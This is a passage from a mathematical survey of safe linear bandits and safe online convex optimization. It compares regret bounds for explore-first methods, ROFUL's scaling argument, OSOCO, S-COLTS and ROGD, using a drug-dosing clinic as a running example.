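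In this example, a square with sides parallel to the axes would have the same second term as the disc, because the disc's sharpness with boxes is √2·Δ for small margins, the same as the square's. Fitting a box into the disc is hardest in the diagonal directions. Turning the square by 45 degrees raises its sharpness to 2Δ.

### From sharpness to an exponent

For polytope-sharp sets, Hutchinson and colleagues choose T′ of order T^{2/3} and obtain regret of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. The same theorem also gives an exponent for other shapes. The general formula below is derived from the theorem but does not appear in the paper.

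Suppose Sharp(Δ) grows like Δ^α for small Δ, with α between 0 and 1. The margin after exploration is of order 1/√T′, so without constants and logarithms the first two terms are

T′ + T · T′^{-α/2}.

They are equal when T′^{1+α/2} = T, which gives

T′ = T^{2/(2+α)}.

The regret bound is of the same order, since this exponent is always above 1/2, which makes the third term smaller. Every convex set with an interior has α = 1 and a bound of T^{2/3}. The cusp has α = 1/2 and a bound of T^{4/5}. A sharper cusp, |y| ≤ x³, has α = 1/3 and a bound of T^{6/7}. The disc with a protruding segment has α = 0 and a bound of order T, which does not guarantee sublinear regret.

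Choosing this T′ requires knowing α. If the learner explores for T^{2/3} rounds in the cusp, the second term is T^{5/6} instead of T^{4/5}. For a million rounds, that is 100,000 instead of about 63,000.

Corners and cusps affect the regret bound differently as the horizon grows. If sharpness is κΔ, the two terms sum to T′ + κT/√T′, and the best T′ makes this 3(κT/2)^{2/3}. The bound therefore grows as κ^{2/3} as the corner gets sharper. The totals below use the round-ball sharpness from the earlier table and the best T′ in each case, with the other constants set to 1.

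| Region | Total for a million rounds | Total for a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | 18,900 | 1.9 million |
| Square | 23,800 | 2.4 million |
| Corner with φ = 5° | 96,000 | 9.6 million |
| Cusp \|y\| ≤ x² | 104,000 | 26 million |

The regret bound for the 5-degree corner is about five times the bound for the disc at both horizons. The bound for the cusp starts out close to the corner's but grows faster.

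### A disc gets T^{2/3} as well

Among convex sets, sharpness changes the constant in the bound but leaves the exponent at 2/3, even for the disc, which has no corners and the smallest sharpness of any shape. Sharp(Δ) is never below Δ, so α cannot exceed 1 and the general bound cannot fall below T^{2/3} for any region. The theorem therefore separates regions with sharpness proportional to Δ from cusps and other sets where sharpness shrinks more slowly, but it cannot identify the regions where a learner can achieve √T.

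As in the analysis of Safe-LUCB, the exponent is 2/3 because the proof keeps the margin ℓ at its value from the end of exploration and ignores what the learner later finds out about the constraint. Hutchinson and colleagues prove no lower bound, so their analysis doesn't show that corners make T^{2/3} regret unavoidable. The ROFUL paper gives a √T regret guarantee for linear rewards and convex E.

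### When some responses are noisier than others

If one response is noisier than another, the error box is longer in one direction, which can make it harder or easier to fit into a corner. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where some of the noise is deliberate. A central coordinator picks actions for several agents whose responses must jointly stay in a safe set. Each agent protects its privacy by adding random noise to its response before sharing it, so more privacy means a longer error bar on that response.

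The analysis divides each response by the radius of its confidence set, which turns the error box into a cube, and then uses the sharpness of the rescaled region. Zibaie and colleagues computed the sharpness exactly for a simplex with one corner where the sides meet at right angles (in two dimensions, a right triangle with its legs along the axes). For n agents, the sharpness is smallest when all the legs are equally long after rescaling, when it equals √(4n² − 3n)·Δ. This gives 3.2Δ for two agents and 19.2Δ for ten. With two agents, the sharpness is 5.1Δ if one leg of the triangle is twice as long as the other.

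Sharpness is therefore lowest when each agent's error bar is proportional to the room that the constraint leaves that agent. When the added noise is the only noise, Zibaie and colleagues recommend adding it in this proportion, which gives less privacy to an agent with a tight limit. No agent can have more privacy within the same regret budget unless another accepts less. In a simulation with three agents and 30,000 rounds, this allocation had lower regret than the alternatives they tried. Their regret bound for the simplex still grows like T^{2/3}, with an extra factor of (log T)^{1/3}, so this allocation too improves only the constant.

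### The simulation

Hutchinson and colleagues tested how sharpness affects regret using three octahedra, each shaped like two pyramids joined at the base. All three reach 10 units from the centre along two axes, but along the third they reach 10, 20 and 30 units. The reward is the response along that third axis, so the best response is always at the tip, which is narrower in the longer shapes. The learner explored for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, and the plotted regret covers only the remaining 900, averaged over six trials. They conclude that the results give some support to the sublinear bound and indicate that sharpness affects regret.

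The three shapes differ in length as well as in the angle of the tip. Their best rewards are 10, 20 and 30, and the best actions in the second and third shapes are two and three times as long as in the first. Error bars grow with the length of the action, so a longer shape would have larger errors at its best action even if all the tips were equally narrow. With box margins, the sharpness at the tips is 3Δ, 5Δ and 7Δ, so the same margin loses a slightly smaller share of the best reward in the longer shapes.

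The authors designed the polytopes to have the same maximum shrinkage, 10. They do if the margin is a ball in the 1-norm, where length is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. If the margin is a box, as in the theorem, the maximum shrinkages are 3.3, 4.0 and 4.3. The plot labels the shapes with condition numbers K of 1, 3 and 4.4, but by the paper's definition the first should be 2.

A single horizon of 1,000 rounds is also too little to estimate an exponent. The T^{2/3} rate describes how total regret grows when the learner chooses a new T′ for each horizon, but here T′ stayed at 100. With T′ fixed, the second term of the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds after exploration. If regret grew more slowly than that in the simulation, it was probably because the learner kept improving its estimate of the constraint after exploration, and the bound doesn't account for this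 improvement. All three shapes are also convex polytopes, so the theorem gives them the same exponent. Testing the exponent would require several horizons and a region such as the cusp.

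## Why can a region with sharp corners still be learned at rate √T?

A clinic that is unsure whether a mixture of drugs is too toxic can lower the dose while keeping the drugs in the same ratio. The reduction needed depends on the uncertainty in the toxicity estimate and on how far a zero dose is below the toxicity limit, but not on the angle of the safe region's nearest corner. Hutchinson and colleagues used this idea to build ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits). Its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the best action lies on the unknown boundary, and it needs no separate exploration phase.

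### Choosing a direction and shortening the step

ROFUL works in the clinic's linear model. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the estimates θ̂ and â, the data matrix V and the radius β from all readings so far.
2. In the optimistic set, find the action x̃ with the highest plausible reward, θ̂·x̃ + β‖x̃‖_{V⁻¹}.
3. Find the largest fraction γ, at most 1, for which γx̃ lies in the pessimistic set. If an action of length b/S in the same direction is longer, use that instead (or x̃ itself, if x̃ is shorter than b/S), because the bound S already guarantees that it is safe.
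4. Play x = γx̃ and record both readings.

The second step uses optimistic estimates of both the reward and the toxicity of x̃, so x̃ may be unsafe. The learner uses it only to pick a direction. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that choosing a direction is the main problem in safe linear bandits. If the best action has a positive reward, it must be the longest safe action in its direction, because lengthening it would increase the reward.

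### The scaling inequality

Write w̃ for ‖x̃‖_{V⁻¹}, so that the error bar at x̃ is βw̃. Since x̃ is in the optimistic set,

â·x̃ − βw̃ ≤ b.

Adding two error bars to both sides gives

â·x̃ + βw̃ ≤ b + 2βw̃.

The left side is now the highest plausible toxicity of x̃. Both of its terms are proportional to the dose, so multiplying x̃ by

α = b / (b + 2βw̃)

brings the highest plausible toxicity down to b or less. The shortened action is in the pessimistic set. The reward lost by shortening is

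(1 − α) θ·x̃ ≤ (2βw̃/b) θ·x̃.

One more step is necessary before these losses can be summed. The elliptical potential lemma covers only the actions the learner plays, and w̃ belongs to x̃, which the learner may never play. But the played action is x = γx̃, so its own error length is w = γw̃. Since γ is at least α, we have γb + 2βw ≥ b, and therefore

1 − γ ≤ 2βw/b.

The learner also loses reward when it picks the wrong direction. Because the best safe action x* is in the optimistic set, the usual optimism argument bounds this loss by 2βw̃. That equals 2βw/γ, and γ is at least b/S, so this loss is at most 2Sβw/b. The total loss in the round is at most

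2 (‖θ‖ + S)/b · βw.

Summing over rounds with the elliptical potential lemma gives the √T bound.

With a single drug and constants ignored, the error after t patients is about 1/√t, and the clinic loses about that much on the next patient. These losses add up to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T, which is about 2√T, or 2,000 for a million patients. The explore-first calculation gave about 18,900 because the error stayed at 1/√T′ for every patient after exploration.

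Amani and colleagues had already used a shortened copy of x* in their proof. But in their model, playing x may leave the error at Bx unchanged, so the lemma cannot bound the sum. In the clinic's model, by contrast, each dose of a mixture gives a toxicity reading for that same mixture.

### One round with three products

Suppose the clinic has three products: drug 1, drug 2, and a mixture with 0.6 units of drug 1 and 0.8 of drug 2 per unit of length. Doses have length at most 1, the limit is b = 0.6, and S = 1. So far, about 6,900 patients have had drug 1 alone and 1,700 drug 2 alone, all at a dose of 0.6. The data matrix is then diagonal with entries of about 2,500 and 625, and β is about 2.5 for the noise level used earlier. The estimates are â = (0.8, 0.5) and θ̂ = (0.6, 0.4).

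| Product | Toxicity per unit | Highest possibly safe dose | Highest certified dose | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.800 | 0.706 | 0.520 |
| Drug 2 | 0.50 ± 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Mixture | 0.88 ± 0.085 | 0.755 | 0.621 | 0.578 |

The last column shows the most each product could plausibly earn at its highest possibly safe dose. The mixture has the highest value, so x̃ is the mixture at 0.755. Its error bar is 0.0645, so the inequality gives α = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.129) = 0.823. The clinic gives a dose of 0.823 × 0.755 = 0.621, which equals the highest certified dose.

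If the estimates are correct, the best safe treatment is the mixture at 0.682, with a reward of 0.464. The patient gets a reward of 0.423, so the regret in this round is 0.041. The bound for this round is about 0.30, which is quite loose.

If the next 10,000 patients all got the mixture, its certified dose would rise to about 0.65 and the loss per patient would fall to about 0.02. But ROFUL would switch to drug 1 before then, once the shrinking error bar brought the mixture's highest plausible reward below drug 1's.

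### Where the shape of the region enters

The argument uses the shape of the action set once, when it replaces x̃ with a shorter copy. The copy must also be in the set, so the set must be *star-shaped* around the origin, meaning that it contains the whole segment from the origin to each of its points. The set does not have to be convex or have an interior. For the three products, the set consists of three line segments that meet at the zero dose. No dose in it has margin in every direction, so sharpness is not defined for this set, but the √T guarantee still applies.

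The two analyses give very different bounds for the cusp |y| ≤ x², which is star-shaped around (1, 0), the middle of its wide end. If the cusp is a known limit on the doses and (1, 0) is a safe action with slack b, ROFUL's regret is of order √T, whereas the bound based on sharpness was of order T^{4/5}. For a disc with a line segment sticking straight out of it, the sharpness bound was of order T, but ROFUL's regret is again of order √T if the known safe action is the disc's centre.

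The argument also requires slack between the origin's toxicity, which is 0, and the limit b. Because of this slack, moving x̃ a fraction of the way back to the origin makes room below the limit. When b is smaller, the learner has to move x̃ back further, so the bound contains 1/b.

A corner can still raise the constant through this slack. Two cases are worth separating:

- **A known side meets the unknown limit.** The angle can be as small as we like without changing b, so it has no effect on the bound.
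- **Two unknown limits meet.** Suppose the tip is at distance 1 from the origin and each side makes an angle of 5 degrees with the bisector. The origin is then at most sin 5° = 0.087 from the nearer side. With constraint vectors of length 1, the slack is at most 0.087, so 1/b is at least 11.5.

The sharpness factor of the 5-degree corner is also 11.5. A narrow corner between unknown limits therefore increases the regret bound in both analyses, but in this one the bound still grows as √T.

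The dependence on dimension can also improve when the number of directions is finite, as with the three products. Hutchinson and colleagues' Safe-PE (safe phased elimination) works in phases that double in length. It samples the actions with the widest error bars, drops directions with low estimated reward, and lengthens the safe step in the others. Its regret is of order √(dT)/b², up to logarithms, when the number of directions is far below 2^d. In a simulation with ten coordinate directions, ROFUL still had lower regret, even though its regret bound is larger.

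### Several responses and a convex safe region

The argument extends to a vector of n responses, Ax, that must lie in a known convex set G. The matrix A is unknown, and the learner sees Ax plus noise. Hutchinson and colleagues assume that G contains a ball of radius r around the origin, and r replaces the slack b.

The error box around the response to x̃ has half-width βw̃. The pessimistic set again holds the actions whose whole box lies in G, and the optimistic set holds those whose box touches G. For x̃, pick a point u where the box touches G, and multiply everything by α. The smaller box around the estimated response to αx̃ lies within a box of half-width 2αβw̃ around αu. By the fact about convex sets that also bounded their sharpness, G contains a ball of radius (1 − α)r around αu. The larger box fits in that ball if

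2√n αβw̃ ≤ (1 − α)r,

where √n is the ratio between the radius of a ball and the half-width of the largest box inside it. Solving for α gives

α = r / (r + 2√n βw̃).

This is the earlier formula with b replaced by r/√n. If S bounds the length of θ and of every row of A, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ (4√n S/r) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

The definition of the radius β_T now splits the error probability among the reward and the n responses. In simulations where G was a ball, regret divided by √t levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

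The proof uses convexity only to connect u to the points of the small ball, so it would also work for a non-convex G that contains every segment from the ball to the rest of the set. This is an inference from the proof, not a stated theorem. An L-shaped region qualifies if the ball sits where the two arms meet. The cusp doesn't qualify as G, because a segment inside the region can reach the tip only from points on the axis of symmetry.

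### What the explore-first method does differently

*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* gives a T^{2/3} upper bound on regret for convex regions. This is consistent with ROFUL's √T, which is also an upper bound but relies on different assumptions.

The explore-first learner first samples in all directions, including many that will never be worth playing. ROFUL samples only along directions that might be best, and its bound uses each new reading. ROFUL also doesn't need to know T, the sharpness or the maximum shrinkage in advance.

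In return, the explore-first analysis covers more general problems. Its reward can be any known Lipschitz function of the response (one with slope at most M), while ROFUL's reward is linear. It doesn't require a star-shaped action set or a convex safe region, but it does require the set of initially safe actions to have an interior, so it doesn't apply to the three products as they stand.

### Would the scaling argument work for a Lipschitz reward?

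The more general reward might explain the slower rate, and we can test this by applying the scaling argument to that reward. We infer the result below from the two proofs, and neither paper states it.

Suppose the explore-first model, with response Θx, known reward f(Θx) and safe region E, also has an action set that is star-shaped around the origin, and that E is convex and contains a ball of radius r around the origin. The learner searches over all pairs of an action x and a matrix Θ̃ in the confidence set for which Θ̃x lies in E. It picks the pair (x̃, Θ̃) with the highest f(Θ̃x̃), shortens x̃ to γx̃ as before, and plays the shortened action.

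The pair (x*, Θ) is among the candidates, so f(Θ̃x̃) is at least the best safe reward. The loss in the round is therefore at most

f(Θ̃x̃) − f(γΘx̃) ≤ M ‖Θ̃x̃ − γΘx̃‖.

Both responses lie in E, so f only has to be Lipschitz there. The distance between them has two parts. Replacing Θ̃ with Θ moves the response by at most 2√n βw̃, and shortening the action moves it by at most (1 − γ)√n S. By the inequalities already derived, each part is at most 2nSβw/r, where w belongs to the played action. Hence

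R_T ≤ (4MnS/r) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

So the argument carries over, and the regret is of order √T. Under these assumptions, the response must be linear because the error bar must shrink in proportion to the action, but the reward need not be.

The disc of radius 0.6 from the discussion of sharpness, with the same constants, allows a comparison in numbers.

| Upper bound on regret | A million patients | A billion patients |
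|---|---|---|
| Explore-first, Lipschitz reward | 346,000 | 34 million |
| Scaling, Lipschitz reward (inferred) | 268,000 | 12 million |
| Scaling, linear reward | 191,000 | 8.3 million |

The two Lipschitz bounds are fairly close at a million patients. At a billion, the explore-first bound is about three times the other because it has a larger exponent.

### Earlier algorithms with the same rate

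Algorithms before ROFUL had already reached √T regret when the learner gets constraint readings. Safe-LTS, the Thompson sampling method of Moradipari and colleagues, has regret of order d^{3/2}√T. OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), which Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh, Bartlett and Jiang published in 2021, has regret of order d√T. It was designed for a slightly different constraint, in which the learner picks a probability distribution over actions and only the average has to be safe.

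Both algorithms choose directly from the pessimistic set, which may not contain x*. They make up for this by exaggerating the uncertainty about the reward. Hutchinson and colleagues analyse a generic version for their own setting, which maximizes

θ̂·x + κβ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, with κ = 1 + 2S/b,

where S bounds the length of θ. The scaling inequality appears in this proof as well. A shortened copy of x* is in the pessimistic set, and the larger bonus is just enough to make that copy look at least as good as x* really is. The regret is then at most

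2(1 + S/b) β_T √(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

With b = 0.6 and S = 1, κ is 4.33. In the round with three products, this method would give drug 2 at full dose, because drug 2 has the longest error bar. The loss would be 0.064, compared with ROFUL's 0.041, although a single round is weak evidence about total regret.

ROFUL's upper bound can be higher than the generic method's. In the earlier example with two drugs and a million patients, the bounds are about 134,000 for ROFUL and 107,000 for the generic method. ROFUL has the better bound when the assumed limit on θ is loose and the assumed limit on a is close to b. Simulations with 30 random problems in each setting are partly consistent with this. ROFUL had lower average regret when b was between 0.25 and 1. When b was between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and ROFUL's results varied more.

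### Costs that change from round to round

In *online convex optimization*, an adversary picks a new convex loss function each round, and the learner sees the whole function after acting. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed safe action. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, extended this setting to unknown constraints Ax ≤ b that the learner observes through noisy measurements. Their algorithm explores around a known safe action for T^{2/3} rounds, then runs gradient descent inside a fixed pessimistic estimate of the safe region. This gives T^{2/3} regret, and the paper leaves open whether a better rate is possible without stronger assumptions.

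Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, obtained √T regret, up to logarithmic factors, under the same assumptions. Their algorithm, OSOCO (optimistically safe online convex optimization), uses an ordinary online optimizer to choose x̃ from the optimistic set, shortens x̃ until it is in the pessimistic set, and plays the result.

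The cost of shortening follows from the scaling inequality, with the smallest entry of b in place of b. If costs have slope at most G and the action set fits in a ball of diameter D, this part of the regret is at most

(4DG/b_min) β_T √(3dT log T).

The proof needs only a bound on the slope, so it confirms the part of the Lipschitz argument about shortening. The rest of the regret is what the learner would incur by playing x̃ itself. The optimizer's usual guarantee covers this part because the optimistic set contains the best safe action.

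A changing optimistic set would disrupt the optimizer, so OSOCO updates the set only when the determinant of the data matrix doubles, which happens on the order of d log T times. The set is also non-convex, which rules out standard gradient descent. A version that replaces this set with a union of 2d convex sets is much faster to compute, but its regret grows like d^{3/2}√T instead of d√T.

The learner could instead play the certified action closest to x̃. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh prefer shortening x̃ because the shortened action keeps the same direction, so the reading still reduces the uncertainty about x̃. In their simulations, averaged over 30 trials, OSOCO had lower regret than Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm. A method that allows violations had the lowest regret, but it often broke the limits.

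The learner here sees each cost function in full and gets bandit feedback only about the constraint. The improvement from T^{2/3} to √T therefore applies to learning the constraint, and doesn't by itself establish a √T rate when the learner must also learn the reward from single noisy values.

### A safe action other than the zero dose

So far the known safe action has had zero toxicity and slack b. A clinic might instead start from an established treatment whose exact toxicity it doesn't know. Gangrade and Saligrama handle this case with S-COLTS, a version of their constrained Thompson sampling method that never violates the limits. The known safe action's *reward gap* G₀ is how much less it earns than the best safe action, and m₀ is its margin under the tightest limit. S-COLTS first repeats the known safe action until it has estimated m₀ to within a factor of two, which takes about 1/m₀²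 rounds. In each later round, it picks a promising action and moves it towards the known safe action until it can certify that the result is safe.

With high probability the regret is of order

(1 + G₀/m₀) √(d³T) + (G₀/m₀) · d²/m₀,

up to logarithms. The ratio G₀/m₀ comes from the same trade-off as before. Making up for an error of size e requires moving a fraction of about e/m₀ towards the safe action, and each unit of that fraction costs G₀ in reward. Gangrade and Saligrama point out that all known regret bounds for learners that must always be safe contain such a factor.

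Starting from a better safe action does not necessarily reduce the factor. In the example with three products, the zero dose has a reward gap of 0.464 and a margin of 0.6, so the factor is 1.77. If the clinic starts instead from half the best dose of the mixture, the gap and the margin both halve. The factor is still 1.77, but the second term doubles because of the extra 1/m₀. With a single limit, the factor is the same for any starting point on the segment between the zero dose and a best action on the boundary. To lower it, the clinic would need a safe treatment with a high reward relative to the toxicity it uses up.

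S-COLTS also avoids ROFUL's most difficult computation, the search for x̃ over a non-convex optimistic set, which Gangrade and Saligrama call computationally infeasible. S-COLTS instead draws one random vector, scales it to the current uncertainty, adds it to the reward estimate and subtracts it from every constraint estimate. With a fixed positive probability, the true best action is then feasible in the perturbed problem, and its perturbed reward is at least its true reward. If the action set is a polytope, the learner only has to solve a linear program in each round. In exchange, the regret bound grows by a factor of √d.

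The theorem assumes a convex action set, but the algorithm and the proof only move actions towards the known safe one. Gangrade and Saligrama note that a set star-shaped around that action is enough. Their example is a choice among several treatments, each with its own adjustable dose.

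## What does a curved boundary buy the learner?

Suppose the clinic knows that the permitted dose pairs form a disc of radius 1 around the zero dose, and only the benefits θ are unknown. If θ has length 1, the best pair lies on the edge of the disc in the direction of θ. If the clinic picks the edge point at an angle ε from that direction, it gets a benefit of cos ε instead of 1, so it loses 1 − cos ε, or about ε²/2. Now suppose the clinic knows the best direction but not the radius. If it can certify doses as safe only up to radius 1 − ε, it loses ε.

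| Error ε | Loss from aiming ε off, known disc | Loss from stopping ε short of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 |

Curvature reduces the regret from errors *along* the boundary. Near the best point, the edge of the disc runs almost at right angles to θ, so moving along it hardly changes the reward. But an error *across* the boundary, in estimating where the edge is, adds its full size to the regret. This is why the explore-first bound for the disc is no better than T^{2/3}, even though no region has lower sharpness.

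A flat side doesn't reduce the loss from errors along the boundary either. Take the square with corners at (±1, ±1), and let θ point almost straight up, leaning to the right by a small angle a. The best action is the top right corner. If the estimate leans slightly to the left instead, the learner picks the top left corner, 2 units away, and loses 2 sin a. An angle error only slightly larger than a can therefore cause a loss of about 2a.

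### Explore-first methods on a known curved set

After T′ exploration rounds, the estimates are off by about 1/√T′. On a known disc the loss in each later round is the square of that, 1/T′. When the edge itself is uncertain, the loss is 1/√T′, as in the earlier explore-first calculation. Without constants:

| What is unknown | Total loss | Best T′ | A million rounds | A billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
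| Best direction on a known disc | T′ + T/T′ | √T | 2,000 | 63,000 |
| Position of the edge | T′ + T/√T′ | (T/2)^{2/3} | 18,900 | 1.9 million |

If both are unknown, the second kind of error dominates and the rate is T^{2/3}.

Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2010), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, proved the √T result for a broad class of known action sets. Write u(θ) for the best action when the reward vector is θ. Their condition, *smooth best arm response*, requires the best action to be unique and to move gradually as θ turns:

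‖u(θ) − u(θ′)‖ ≤ J ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′ of length 1.

The proof that errors get squared is short. Let θ̂ be the estimate, so the learner plays u(θ̂). This action is at least as good as u(θ) when judged by θ̂, so the loss θ·(u(θ) − u(θ̂)) is at most

(θ̂ − θ)·(u(θ̂) − u(θ)).

The first factor is the estimation error. The second is the distance the best action moves because of that error, which the condition bounds by a multiple of the error. The loss is therefore at most 2J‖θ̂ − θ‖²/‖θ‖. The factor 2/‖θ‖ comes from scaling θ̂ and θ to length 1. It is large when θ is short, because a small error then turns the estimate through a large angle.

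A compact set meets the condition exactly when it is an intersection of balls of radius J. The unit ball has J = 1. An ellipse with half-axes 1 and 0.1 has J = 10, the radius of curvature on its flattest part. Polytopes fail for every J because their sides are flat, which makes the best action jump from one corner to another as θ passes the direction perpendicular to a side. Sets with sharp corners can still qualify, such as the lens where two discs overlap.

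The algorithm of Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis works in cycles and doesn't require T in advance. In cycle c it plays d fixed exploratory actions once each, re-estimates θ from all exploratory rounds so far, and then plays the action that is best under the new estimate c times. The squared error in cycle c is of order d/c, so the c greedy rounds add regret of order d in total, the same order as the exploration in that cycle. Since c cycles take roughly c²/2 rounds, the total regret is of order d√T. With two drugs and a million patients, the clinic would go through about 1,400 cycles and use about 2,800 patients for exploration.

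No algorithm can improve on this order. For the unit sphere with standard normal noise, every algorithm provably has regret of at least 0.006·d√T on some problem once T is at least d².

On compact sets without a curved boundary, a small estimation error can have a disproportionate effect on the greedy choice. A method based on confidence ellipsoids handles these sets, with regret of order d√T·(log T)^{3/2}. When the set is known, curvature therefore makes a simpler algorithm good enough and removes some logarithmic factors, but it doesn't change the power of T, which is 1/2 either way.

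### Between a disc and a flat side

The region x⁴ + y⁴ ≤ 1 looks like a square with rounded corners. Its boundary is curved, but the curvature falls to zero at the middle of each side. *Uniform convexity* describes this kind of boundary with an exponent q. For any two points of the set at distance ℓ, the set must contain a small copy of itself around their midpoint, with a size at least proportional to ℓ^q. The disc satisfies this with q = 2, which is called strong convexity, while the rounded square has q = 4.

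At the top of the rounded square, the edge drops by about s⁴/4 at a horizontal distance s. If the reward vector leans by a small angle e, the best action moves sideways by about e^{1/3}, which is much more than e. A learner that stays at the top loses about ¾·e^{4/3}. For e = 0.01, the loss is 0.0016, compared with 0.00005 on the disc and up to 0.02 on the flat-sided square.

In general the loss is of order e^p, where p = q/(q − 1). Putting this into the explore-first calculation gives

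T′ + T · T′^{-p/2},

and the best choice of T′ leads to regret of order T^{2/(2+p)}. The exponent is 1/2 for the disc, 3/5 for the rounded square and 2/3 in the limit of a flat side. These rates are an inference from the squared-error argument, and they apply only to explore-first methods, since confidence-ellipsoid methods get √T on all these sets.

*Linear Bandits on Uniformly Convex Sets* (Kerdreux, Roux and colleagues, 2021) studies a harder problem, in which an adversary picks a new linear cost each round and the learner sees only the cost of its own action. The set is known, symmetric around the origin and free of corners. If it is strongly convex, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, compared with d√T for general convex sets. For larger q the bound is d^{1/q}·T^{1/p}, which is d^{1/4}·T^{3/4} for the rounded square. The paper bounds *pseudo-regret*,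 which compares the learner with the best fixed action on average and is a weaker measure than expected regret.

The trade is worthwhile only in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, d^{1/4}·T^{3/4} is smaller than d√T only when the number of rounds, T, is below d³. That limit is 1,000 rounds with 10 dimensions and a billion with 1,000 dimensions. Kerdreux and colleagues have high-dimensional problems in mind, where each dimension is an example in a large dataset.

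A curved boundary also improves the regret bound for Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible θ and plays the best action for it, by a factor that depends on d. Earlier proofs widened the random draws by about √d so that they would often be optimistic, which led to regret of order d^{3/2}√T. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, showed that ordinary draws are enough if the set is strongly convex and smooth, with regret of order d√T·log T. On a curved set, a small change in the drawn θ always changes the action a little, so even draws that aren't optimistic add information. In the known examples where unwidened Thompson sampling fails, the learner keeps playing an action that incurs regret and provides no information.

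The paper lists the sets |x|^p + |y|^p ≤ 1 for every p above 1 as examples, but the rounded square (p = 4) does not satisfy its condition. The condition caps the loss from a small error e at a multiple of e², and the loss for the rounded square grows as e^{4/3}. Discs and ellipsoids do satisfy the condition.

### An unknown curved limit with exact readings

In all of these results the learner knows the set. When the limit is unknown, errors across the boundary reappear, and curvature can't lessen them, but exact measurements can remove them. *Restrained online gradient descent* (ROGD), from *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024), combines exact measurements with a curved limit.

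The setting is again online convex optimization, with a convex cost f_t in each round. An action x is safe if g(x) ≤ 0, for an unknown convex function g. After playing x_t, the learner sees the gradient of the cost, the value g(x_t) and the gradient ∇g(x_t), all without noise. It must never leave the safe region. It knows a convex action set of diameter at most D, a bound G on the cost gradients, and one safe action, the origin. It also knows two constants that bound how fast g curves. For every pair of actions x and x′,

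g(x′) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(x′ − x) + (M/2)‖x′ − x‖²

g(x′) ≤ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(x′ − x) + (L/2)‖x′ − x‖².

The first line makes the constraint function g strongly convex, and the second makes it smooth. The ratio κ = L/M is at least 1.

With these two inequalities, a single reading defines two balls. Actions that make the right-hand side of the second inequality at most 0 are certainly safe, and they form a ball with center x_t − ∇g(x_t)/L and radius √(‖∇g(x_t)‖²/L² − 2g(x_t)/L). Replacing L by M gives a larger ball that contains every safe action. Intersecting the inner and outer balls with the action set gives the pessimistic and optimistic sets, respectively. No confidence set is needed because the readings have no noise.

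In each round, ROGD takes a gradient step of size η from its previous target and sets the new target x̃ to the point of the optimistic set nearest the result. It then moves from x_t straight towards x̃, as far as the pessimistic set allows, and plays the point it reaches.

The learner can always go at least a fraction 1/κ of the way. To see this, let y = x̃ − x_t. Since x̃ is in the outer ball,

∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖² ≤ −g(x_t).

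Go a fraction α = 1/κ of the way, so that αL = M. The expression that must be at most 0 for the inner ball is then

g(x_t) + α∇g(x_t)·y + α²(L/2)‖y‖² = g(x_t) + α(∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖²) ≤ (1 − α) g(x_t).

The right-hand side is at most 0 because x_t is safe.

In the simplest case, x_t lies on the boundary. Both balls touch the boundary at x_t, and the inner ball is the outer one shrunk by a factor κ towards x_t. If M were 0, the outer ball would become a half-plane. The target could then lie on the tangent line, which meets the inner ball only at x_t, so the learner would be stuck at x_t. ROGD uses strong convexity to rule this out.

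ROFUL shortens actions towards the origin, so it needs slack there. ROGD instead shortens the step from the learner's current point, so the origin may lie on the boundary, and the regret bound has no factor of 1/b.

### The regret of ROGD

Each round's gradient step adds at most ηG to the distance between the played action and the target, and the move towards the target then removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the total. The distance therefore never exceeds (κ − 1)ηG. As with OSOCO, the targets themselves have the ordinary regret of gradient descent. Together,

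R_T ≤ (κ − ½)G²ηT + D²/(2η).

Hutchinson and Alizadeh choose η = D/(G√T) and get

R_T ≤ κDG√T.

With a fully known constraint, the same method has the bound DG√T, so not knowing g multiplies the bound by κ. With the smaller step η = D/(G√((2κ − 1)T)), the paper's inequality gives √(2κ − 1)·DG√T, although the paper doesn't state this version. For κ = 8, the factor falls from 8 to 3.9.

Their first experiment uses the limit

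g(x) = 4‖x‖² + 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2,

the fixed cost x₁ + x₂, and actions in the unit disc. The safe region is part of a disc of radius 0.79 around (−0.25, 0.25), and the best action is about (−0.81, −0.31). The learner receives the constants L = 8 and M = 1, so κ = 8. In fact g curves at rate 8 everywhere, so its true ratio is 1 and the inner ball is exact.

With T = 100, each gradient step has length 0.2. The learner takes the first three steps at full length and reaches (−0.42, −0.42). A fourth full step would end at (−0.57, −0.57), which is unsafe. Projecting onto the outer ball moves the target to (−0.55, −0.49), still slightly outside the safe region, and the learner can go 90% of the way there. The proof shows only that it can go at least 12.5% of the way. In the experiments, Hutchinson and Alizadeh used a simpler rule that takes exactly 12.5% of the step whenever the target is outside the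 inner ball. The regret guarantee also holds for that rule.

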